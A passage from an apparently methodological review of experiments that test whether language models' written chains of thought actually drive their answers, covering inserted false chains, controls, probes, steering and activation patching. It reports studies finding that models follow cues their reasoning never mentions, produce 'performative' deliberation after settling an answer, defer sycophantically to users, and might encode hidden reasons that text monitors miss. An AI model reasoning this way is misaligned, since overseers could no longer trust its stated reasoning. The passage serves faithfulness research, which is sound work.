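The length condition removes far more chains from some tasks than from others. On law-school logic questions, 96.6% of the edited chains were within the limit, compared with 68.2% for competition mathematics and 54.6% for graduate-level science. The share also varied by model. For mathematics, it was 98% for chains from DeepSeek-R1 but 44% for those from Gemma 3 12B, whose edited chains were typically 23% longer than the originals. Comparing placements is still fair if both use the remaining chains, but the remaining questions may be easier or have shorter solutions than the full set. Comparing models is less safe, because each model may lose different questions.

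Filtering out telltale phrases takes more care with reasoning models, because their correct chains also often contain "Wait" or "that's incorrect". If the experimenter filters only the wrong chains, the control chains will contain more self-correction. The experimenter should apply the same filter to both and drop a question if either chain fails. Searching for single words will also remove chains that use them harmlessly, such as "measurement error" in a science problem.

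Roytburg and colleagues call their last condition a "coherent answer flip", but it checks only that the answer has changed. A chain could correctly convert 85 minutes to 1 hour 25 minutes and still end in 11:15. To test coherence, the experimenter can remove the conclusion, give the remaining steps to a person or another model, and ask what answer follows. It should be the target answer. Aggarwal and colleagues found that about a quarter of the corrupted chains their annotators agreed on were incoherent, so this check is necessary.

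Even a chain that passes every filter may contain patterns typical of the model that edited it. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge this risk in using Gemini as the editor. A paraphrase control written by the same model would contain those patterns too.

Inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, which is also worth checking. When a small Microsoft model judged whether chains were correct, its balanced accuracy (guessing scores 50%) was 86.5% for inserted mathematical errors and 79.3% for natural ones. On the logic questions, it did worse on inserted errors (64.6%) than on natural ones (83.0%). The natural errors came from problems that most of the models had failed, so difficulty may explain part of these differences. The results still show that the same editing prompt can produce errors that are much easier to spot on one task than on another.

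### A worked example with both methods

Suppose the invented experiment with 200 questions used prefix forcing, and the experimenter repeats it with re-prompting, using the same questions, chains and forced ending.

| Inserted text | Flips, prefix forcing | Adoption, prefix forcing | Flips, re-prompting | Adoption, re-prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full wrong chain | 45% | 35% | 55% | 50% |
| Own unedited chain | 10% | 3% | 20% | 7% |
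| Excess | 35 points | 32 points | 35 points | 43 points |

The raw flip rate is 10 points higher under re-prompting, but so is the control rate, so subtracting the control rate leaves the two methods with equal excess flip rates. The excess adoption rates differ by 11 points, so an experimenter who measured only flips would wrongly conclude that placement made no difference.

The third answers account for this gap. Their share rises from 7% with the unedited chain to 10% with the wrong one under prefix forcing, but falls from 13% to 5% under re-prompting. The model's own correct chain seems to have led it to change its answer more often when placed in the user's message, perhaps because the new format resembled a request to reconsider. With the wrong chain, more of the changed answers went to the target instead of a third option.

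The bare answer "11:15", and its equivalent for the other questions, produces 20% adoption under prefix forcing and 45% under re-prompting. The argument therefore adds:

- prefix forcing: 35% − 20% = 15 points
- re-prompting: 50% − 45% = 5 points

The control rate cancels out of this calculation because it would be subtracted from both terms. Re-prompting produces more adoption in total, but most of it occurs without any argument. The bare answer alone can produce 38 of the 43 excess points under re-prompting, compared with 17 of 32 under prefix forcing. Without the bare-answer arm, re-prompting would look like the more sensitive test of reasoning, but it may mainly be more sensitive to a stated answer.

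The steps may have an effect larger than 5 points in the user's message, because their effect and that of the stated answer can overlap more when the bare answer already gets 45%. Testing the steps without the stated answer under both methods would settle this.

The sample is also too small to be sure that the argument matters more under prefix forcing. The comparison is

(35% − 20%) − (50% − 45%) = 10 points

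If the four arms were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −3 to 23 points. Narrowing it to ±5 points would take almost 1,400 questions. Using the same questions in every arm usually narrows the interval, so the experimenter should calculate it by resampling whole questions. A rough calculation that again assumes independence gives an interval of about 0.5 to 21.5 points for the 11-point difference in excess adoption.

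### When the methods agree or disagree

The two methods can have similar adoption rates but change different answers. In the invented experiment, prefix forcing produced the target on 70 questions and re-prompting on 100. The overlap would be about 35 questions if the two outcomes were unrelated, and could be as high as 70. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) made a related comparison between suggesting a wrong answer along with the question and suggesting it after the model had answered. For the same question and wrong answer, adoption in the two formats correlated at only 0.49. Experimenters should therefore report how many answers changed under both methods, only one, and neither.

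If adoption is high under both methods, the model may be using the false steps wherever they appear, or it may be copying the final answer in both places. The bare-answer and steps-only arms distinguish these explanations. The questions may also be so hard that the model follows any inserted text, in which case its accuracy without that text will be low.

**A high score under prefix forcing and a low score under re-prompting** would fit Tsui's results for models without reasoning training. The model may check a user's work but continue its own without checking, or it may have had more room to solve the problem again in a new reply. Forcing an immediate answer under both methods removes that extra room, so any remaining gap must have another cause.

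A steering experiment by Tsui somewhat supports the first explanation. Tsui left the error in the model's own turn but shifted the model's internal activations towards their average for cases where the error was in the user's message. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then corrected more errors, while random shifts of the same size generally had little effect. So the way a model represents a text's source can affect its answer.

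The model may also discount any text it is given to read. If so, it should reject its own unedited chain about as often as it rejects the wrong one.

If adoption is low under prefix forcing but high under re-prompting, the model may be deferring to the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* includes a control for this, in which the model is told that only a private grader will see its reply, then asked comprehension questions to check that it has understood who the reader is. If adoption falls when the user is no longer the reader, deference explains at least part of the result.

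The wrong chain may instead fit badly with the model's own reasoning. A model might ignore an odd sentence in its own turn but use it when it comes from someone else. To test this, the experimenter can repeat both methods with text resampled from the model. If adoption rises only under prefix forcing, the poor fit was probably the cause. A third possibility is that the re-prompting arm contained extra wording, such as a request to use the reasoning. The experimenter can check this by using the same words in both arms.

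When adoption is low under both methods, the model may have settled on its answer before it reads the inserted text. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forced answers at successive points in models' own reasoning. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, the answer never changed from the one the model gave without reasoning. Running the experiment separately on questions that the model cannot answer without reasoning would show whether settling early explains the low adoption.

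However, a false argument can mislead a model even on questions it can answer. Qwen3.5-27B almost never missed Ni's 300 questions by itself, but putting the false argument before the question raised its error rate to 67.2%. A low rate on easy questions may mean that the model found the error rather than ignored the text. With free continuation, the experimenter can look for an explicit correction in the new reasoning, though a model can also repair an error without mentioning it.

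The adoption rate may be low because the wrong chains are incoherent or do not lead clearly to the target. A model could take such a chain into account and still not adopt its answer. To check this, the experimenter can show the model each chain without its conclusion and ask which option the reasoning supports. If the model names the target but does not choose it as its own answer, the model can follow the chain and the low adoption rate has another cause.

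## What inserted text can show about the model's own reasoning

Suppose an experimenter has run every control, and a false chain still moves many answers from 11:05 to 11:15. The text can evidently change the answer. To conclude that the model's own chain normally produces its answer, the experimenter has to assume three more things:

- The model uses its own text in the same way as inserted text.
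- The model had not already settled on its answer before it wrote the chain.
- The answer depends on the chain for the reasons that the chain gives.

The first assumption may fail if the inserted text is worded unnaturally or placed in a different turn. The second fails if the model would have answered 11:05 without writing anything, and the third fails if something other than the stated steps influenced the answer.

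The opposite inference is no safer, because good reasoning and indifference to reasoning can produce the same low flip rate.

### Sufficiency and necessity

A chain is causally *sufficient* for an answer if inserting it makes the model give that answer. It is *necessary* if the model would have answered differently without it. Jia and colleagues use "sufficient" in another sense, for how well someone could predict the answer from the chain alone. With a₀ for the baseline answer and t for the target, the two causal quantities are:

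- sufficiency of a false chain: P(answer = t | false chain inserted)
- necessity of the model's own chain: P(answer ≠ a₀ | own chain removed)

A model can follow inserted reasoning in most runs even when it hardly needs its own. For example, it might get the train question right 95% of the time without any reasoning, yet answer 11:15 in 70% of runs when given a false chain.

| Intervention | What it tests | What it leaves open |
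|---|---|---|
| Insert a false or transplanted chain | Whether text can produce another answer | Whether the model needed its own chain |
| Replace the chain with dots, or force an answer before it starts | Whether the model needed its chain | Whether it used the chain when it had one |
| Cut the chain at successive points | How much of the chain the model needed | Whether false text would override the answer |
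| Change one step and keep the rest | Whether the answer depends on that step alone | Whether another step contains the same information |

### Removing the chain and replacing it

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* measured both quantities on four yes/no tasks, using five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It used the ellipsis as the removal test and the edited false chain as the replacement test. OpenAI's GPT-5 made the edits without stating the new answer, so the models could not simply copy it. The table gives the range across the five models, and its last column shows how well the researchers could predict the answer before the chain began.

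| Task | Flips after removal | Flips after a false chain | Predictability (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence contain an anachronism? | 2–14% | 52–78% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Is an action socially acceptable? | 0–2% | 10–38% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 10–52% | 16–54% | 0.81–0.96 |
| Does a statement fit a described order? | 0–20% | 18–40% | 0.69–0.88 |

The gap is clearest in the anachronism task, where the models rarely needed their own chains but followed an inserted false one more than half the time. An experimenter who had inserted only false chains would have concluded that the models relied heavily on their own reasoning.

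These results also complicate the term "post-hoc", which Lanham and colleagues use for reasoning that comes after the conclusion is already guaranteed. If a false chain can overturn an answer more than half the time, the answer was likely in advance but not guaranteed.

The removal figures may not measure necessity accurately. On the task about described orders, Qwen 2.5 3B was right 83.2% of the time with a chain and 72.4% without one. Removing the chain should therefore make at least 13% of its correct answers wrong, yet none of the 50 in the removal test changed. If the true rate were 13%, that would happen about once in 1,000 experiments. This is probably because the removal test kept worked examples with reasoning in the prompt, while the no-chain accuracy test removed the reasoning from them. Gemma 2 9B shows the opposite problem on the sports task. Its accuracy figures imply a loss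 of at least 13%, but 52% of its answers flipped, about what guessing would produce. The ellipsis itself may have disrupted its answers.

### Predicting and steering the answer

The predictions come from a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the chain, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They averaged these over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

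w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The probe scores a new question by how closely its activations point in the direction w. The AUC is the probability that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was lowest for described orders and next lowest for sport, the two tasks where a chain most improved average accuracy across the five models. One would expect this if the models worked out more of those answers while writing.

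A probe may be able to predict a model's answer before the model has settled on it. For example, one anachronism question describes a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A probe could detect that mismatch and predict the answer, even if the model then used its written reasoning to reach that answer. When the researchers translated w into words from the model's vocabulary, they mostly got general concepts such as "impossible" rather than answer labels.

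To test whether the direction w affects the answer, the researchers added a multiple of w to the activations at every token after the prompt. This flipped correct answers more often than adding a random vector of the same size at right angles to w. The random vectors also flipped many answers, but the flip rate levelled off near 50%, as expected if the model were guessing.

Some steered chains contained a false premise that fitted the new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". Others gave true premises and then the opposite conclusion. In one, Gemma 2 2B writes that limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejects the statement that limes are the cheapest. The researchers take such cases as evidence that the model can reach its answer without relying on the chain. But they kept adding w while the model wrote its answer, which may simply have made one answer word more likely.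 Incoherence is another problem, since a language model classified 108 of 200 randomly sampled steered chains as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

Steering has the same limitation as inserting a false chain. It shows that changing the activations along w can produce another answer, but not that the model normally relies on w. Removing that direction from the activations and checking whether the answer changes would better test whether the model needs it.

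OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, behaved differently. Its AUC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and even on that task, steering changed its answers barely more than random vectors did. The paper suggests that reasoning models depend more on their written reasoning, but notes that its steering method may not suit them.

### Answers that the text has not yet disclosed

*Reasoning Theater* predicted the final answers of two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, at successive points throughout their chains. It used a probe that combines activations from all the tokens so far, a forced answer, and a text monitor. The monitor was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the partial chain and named an answer only if the text showed that the model had reached one.

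On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start of the chain, while the monitor's accuracy caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond's graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. The paper summarises this as the difference between how fast the monitor's accuracy rises and how fast the other method's does, so a value near zero means the two rise at about the same rate.

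| Model and task | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The paper calls reasoning "performative" when the model continues to deliberate in writing after its answer is already decodable. For example, when R1 is asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe is more than 90% confident from the start, but R1 writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe favours the answer for Python 2 until R1 writes about a difference in Python 3, and then both the written reasoning and the probe switch to another answer.

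In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux chains from R1, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. Removing those chains would probably have changed few answers. Similarly, in Lanham and colleagues' truncation test, cutting the chain short changed few answers on the original MMLU.

Probes and insertion tests can give different results because they measure different things. An answer that a probe can decode from the start may still change after a false argument is inserted, as on the anachronism task. The monitor measures whether the reasoning text discloses an answer, not how much the text influences it. If a model needs to compare four options before choosing one, the monitor will detect no answer during the comparison, even if the comparison contributes a lot to the choice.

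Some of the text reflected the model's uncertainty. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations appeared in 2.0% of the steps in R1's consistently confident chains and 4.5% of those in its other chains. But these passages did not reliably come just before or just after a change in the probe's confidence, so they are a poor guide to when an answer changes.

### Replacing the chain's internal activations

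*When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter* tried to test whether a model needs its chain of thought to reach its answer, without removing any text. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on a question with a chain and again without one, then copied activations from the second run into the chain's positions in the first. The chain's words stayed in the sequence, but the activations at their positions no longer came from processing them. As a control, they patched the same number of random positions outside the chain.

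Let Δ(chain) be the fall in the log-probability of a reference answer after they patched the chain, and Δ(control) the fall after they patched the other positions. If either value was negative, they set it to zero. The chain's influence is then

max(0, Δ(chain) − Δ(control)) / (Δ(chain) + Δ(control))

If the two falls are 3 and 1, the influence is 0.5. The main pilot had only eight prompts. Two factual questions, one arithmetic problem and one logic problem scored 0, and the other four scored between 0.08 and 0.56. The paper concludes that answers often don't depend on the stated reasoning.

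The evidence for this is weak, partly because the model and the sample are so small. A score of 0 means only that patching the chain lowered the answer's probability no more than patching other text did. If both patches lower the log-probability by 5, the score is 0 even though patching the chain made the answer about 150 times less likely. The reference answers also had log-probabilities of about −12 to −25 before any patching, so even the most likely one had a chance of roughly 1 in 200,000. The test may therefore have measured effects on wordings that the model would almost never use.

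The gap between logic problems and factual questions fits the general pattern in the probe studies, but with eight prompts it could easily be chance.

### Influence without disclosure, and disclosure without influence

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of open model: instruction-tuned models, reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, and distilled models, which learn from text generated by a stronger reasoning model. The eight models answered multiple-choice questions, mostly on tasks where earlier research had found that a chain of thought improves accuracy little or not at all. The researchers asked each model for an answer before the chain and after each step of it, and tracked the probability of the model's final answer.

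Distilled models changed their answers after the chain in 65% of cases, instruction-tuned models in 25% and reasoning models in 24%. Reasoning models' changes were more often corrections than those of instruction-tuned models. The similar rates for these two groups do not fit the suggestion that reasoning models depend more on their chains, although the tasks and models were different.

The 65% may overstate how much the distilled models needed to reason. These models learned from examples that put a chain before the answer, so answering without one is unusual for them. *Reasoning Theater* found that forced answers from distilled models fell behind what a probe could decode, possibly because the forcing text was off-policy. A probe may therefore have been able to decode some answers before the chain, even though the models did not give them when forced.

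In the distilled models, the probability of the final answer often jumped at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the whole chain was necessary, but the last step often states the answer, and a model that copied it would show the same jump.

They then added a misleading cue to the prompt, either by writing that a Stanford professor favoured a random option or by putting the option in metadata before the question. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the cued option and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the chain gave the cue as a reason. If a chain did not mention the cue, they expected the cued answer to be probable from the start and the chain to add little to that probability.

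For two distilled models, the results were often different. On common-sense questions, the chains from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did not mention the cue, but the probability of the cued answer rose as the chain went on. These chains influenced the answer while omitting part of its cause. In contrast, the chains from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, acknowledged the cue on graduate-level science questions, but the probability of the cued answer started high and changed little.

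The distilled model's chain would probably score high on an insertion test and QwQ-32B's low, while a disclosure test would reverse the ranking. Hao and colleagues found a similar split: models followed inserted reasons but rarely disclosed them afterwards. Zaman and Srivastava report that, in some models, more than half of the chains that failed a hint-disclosure test passed another faithfulness test. A faithfulness score can therefore depend heavily on which property the researcher measures.

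### When the edit changes the mechanism

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, raises a more basic objection. A model may use a written step normally until someone edits it, then get the same information from elsewhere. The low flip rate would be real, but it would reflect a process the edit caused.

Researchers gave gpt-oss-20b 256 additions of three-digit numbers, with reasoning chains in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the central part reads "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546." They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model gave the next sum as 641. Across edits of this kind, the next sum changed to match in only 21.1% of cases, which suggests that the model rarely depends on the edited number.

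Two other results suggest it usually does. When the researchers changed both copies of 511, the next sum matched the edit every time. Changing only one copy creates a contradiction, and the model mostly relies on other parts of the text. This is a problem for any test that alters a single step, because a chain often repeats its intermediate results.

The researchers also controlled the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. They recorded attention patterns from 20 unedited chains for other additions and imposed them on the edited chains. The next sum then matched the edit in 73.3% of cases, compared with 14.7% when the patterns came from 20 edited chains. Imposing a pattern from another problem therefore did not raise the rate by itself. The edit had evidently shifted attention away from the altered number.

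When the model could continue freely after an edit, it usually repaired the error. Of 60 continuations that the researchers read, 44 corrected the error openly, 2 followed it to a wrong answer, and 14 reached the correct answer without first acknowledging the mistake. In one of those 14, the edit put "252 + 500" in place of 252 + 175, and the model added "- 325" to get back to the right total. The model seems to have been justifying an answer it had already computed. Even an open correction is ambiguous, because the model may have noticed either the error itself or a conflict with an answer it had already computed.

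Kang and colleagues conclude that an intervention does not necessarily reveal the mechanism that operates without it. But their own evidence comes from an intervention. If interventions could reveal nothing about ordinary reasoning, the 73.3% result would not show that the model normally uses the number. The experiment shows that researchers can detect a side effect of an intervention and sometimes reduce it, so the right response to the objection is better controls.

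Freezing attention does not always solve the problem. When the researchers changed the step that prepares the final sum for copying, freezing attention lowered the rate with either kind of pattern. At the first sum, attention patterns from edited chains often made the model produce random numbers. The procedure can itself cause damage and requires access to the model's internals.

The objection applies mainly to low flip rates, since this side effect hides a real dependence. A high flip rate is harder to explain this way, but not impossible, because an intervention can also activate a pathway the model does not normally use.

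Researchers can also gather evidence without editing the reasoning, for example by using a probe to read activations during an ordinary run. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* used realistic question pairs with no inserted bias, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 16.3% of the pairs unfaithfully, ChatGPT-4o 7.0% and DeepSeek-R1 5.3%. These methods avoid the side effects of editing, but they can't show by themselves which step caused an answer. The evidence is stronger when a probe shows the answer changing at a certain step of an unedited chain and a controlled edit to that step also changes the answer.

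### Whether a faithful chain has to cause the answer

Even a perfect test of influence would leave the question of faithfulness open. In *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a 2024 essay, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that insertion tests really ask whether a model's behaviour fits this diagram:

question → chain of thought → answer

Researchers often call a chain faithful if the answer depends on it alone. According to the essay, this property is neither necessary nor sufficient for the chain to reflect how the model reached its answer.

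It isn't necessary because the same internal reasoning could produce both the chain and the answer:

chain of thought ← internal reasoning → answer

This is most plausible for easy questions, such as the train sum for a model that can do it without writing.

Showing that the answer depends on the chain isn't sufficient to show that the stated argument led to the answer, because the answer could depend on something in the chain that readers cannot see. For example, a chain might appear to argue for A because of B, while its choice of words encodes a different reason, C. Lanham and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the chain, and found little sign of such encoding in their 2023 model.

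The essay also questions whether a model should follow an inserted error at all. In its thought experiment, a machine takes control of a person's voice and makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian. The machine then starts a sentence about the language most commonly spoken in Paris and switches off just before the last word. The person can finish with "French," which contradicts their earlier words, or "Italian," which is false. A model is in a similar position after an inserted mistake, but an insertion test would count a correct answer against it.

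This is a strong argument against treating a low flip rate as proof of unfaithfulness, but it doesn't show that an unused chain is accurate. An accurate description and a plausible invention could look identical, and every edit could have the same effect on the answer in both cases. Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain to affect the answer, and one advantage of that requirement is that researchers can test it.

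The essay is more optimistic about hard problems. A model can do only a limited number of consecutive operations before it produces its next token, so for a longer calculation it has to write intermediate results as tokens and read them back. This would explain why R1's answers became decodable only gradually on graduate-level science questions, but were often decodable from the start on exam questions. The written tokens would then be necessary, though they could still contain information a human reader misses.

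For easier questions, researchers would have to look inside the model for the steps as well as the answer. In the train example, a probe would need to find 1 hour 25 minutes and 10:40 in the activations before the model writes them, and changing those values there should change the arrival time. The probe studies of R1 and the Gemma and Qwen models decode only the final answer. They can show that the answer was available early, but not whether the chain describes how the model got it.
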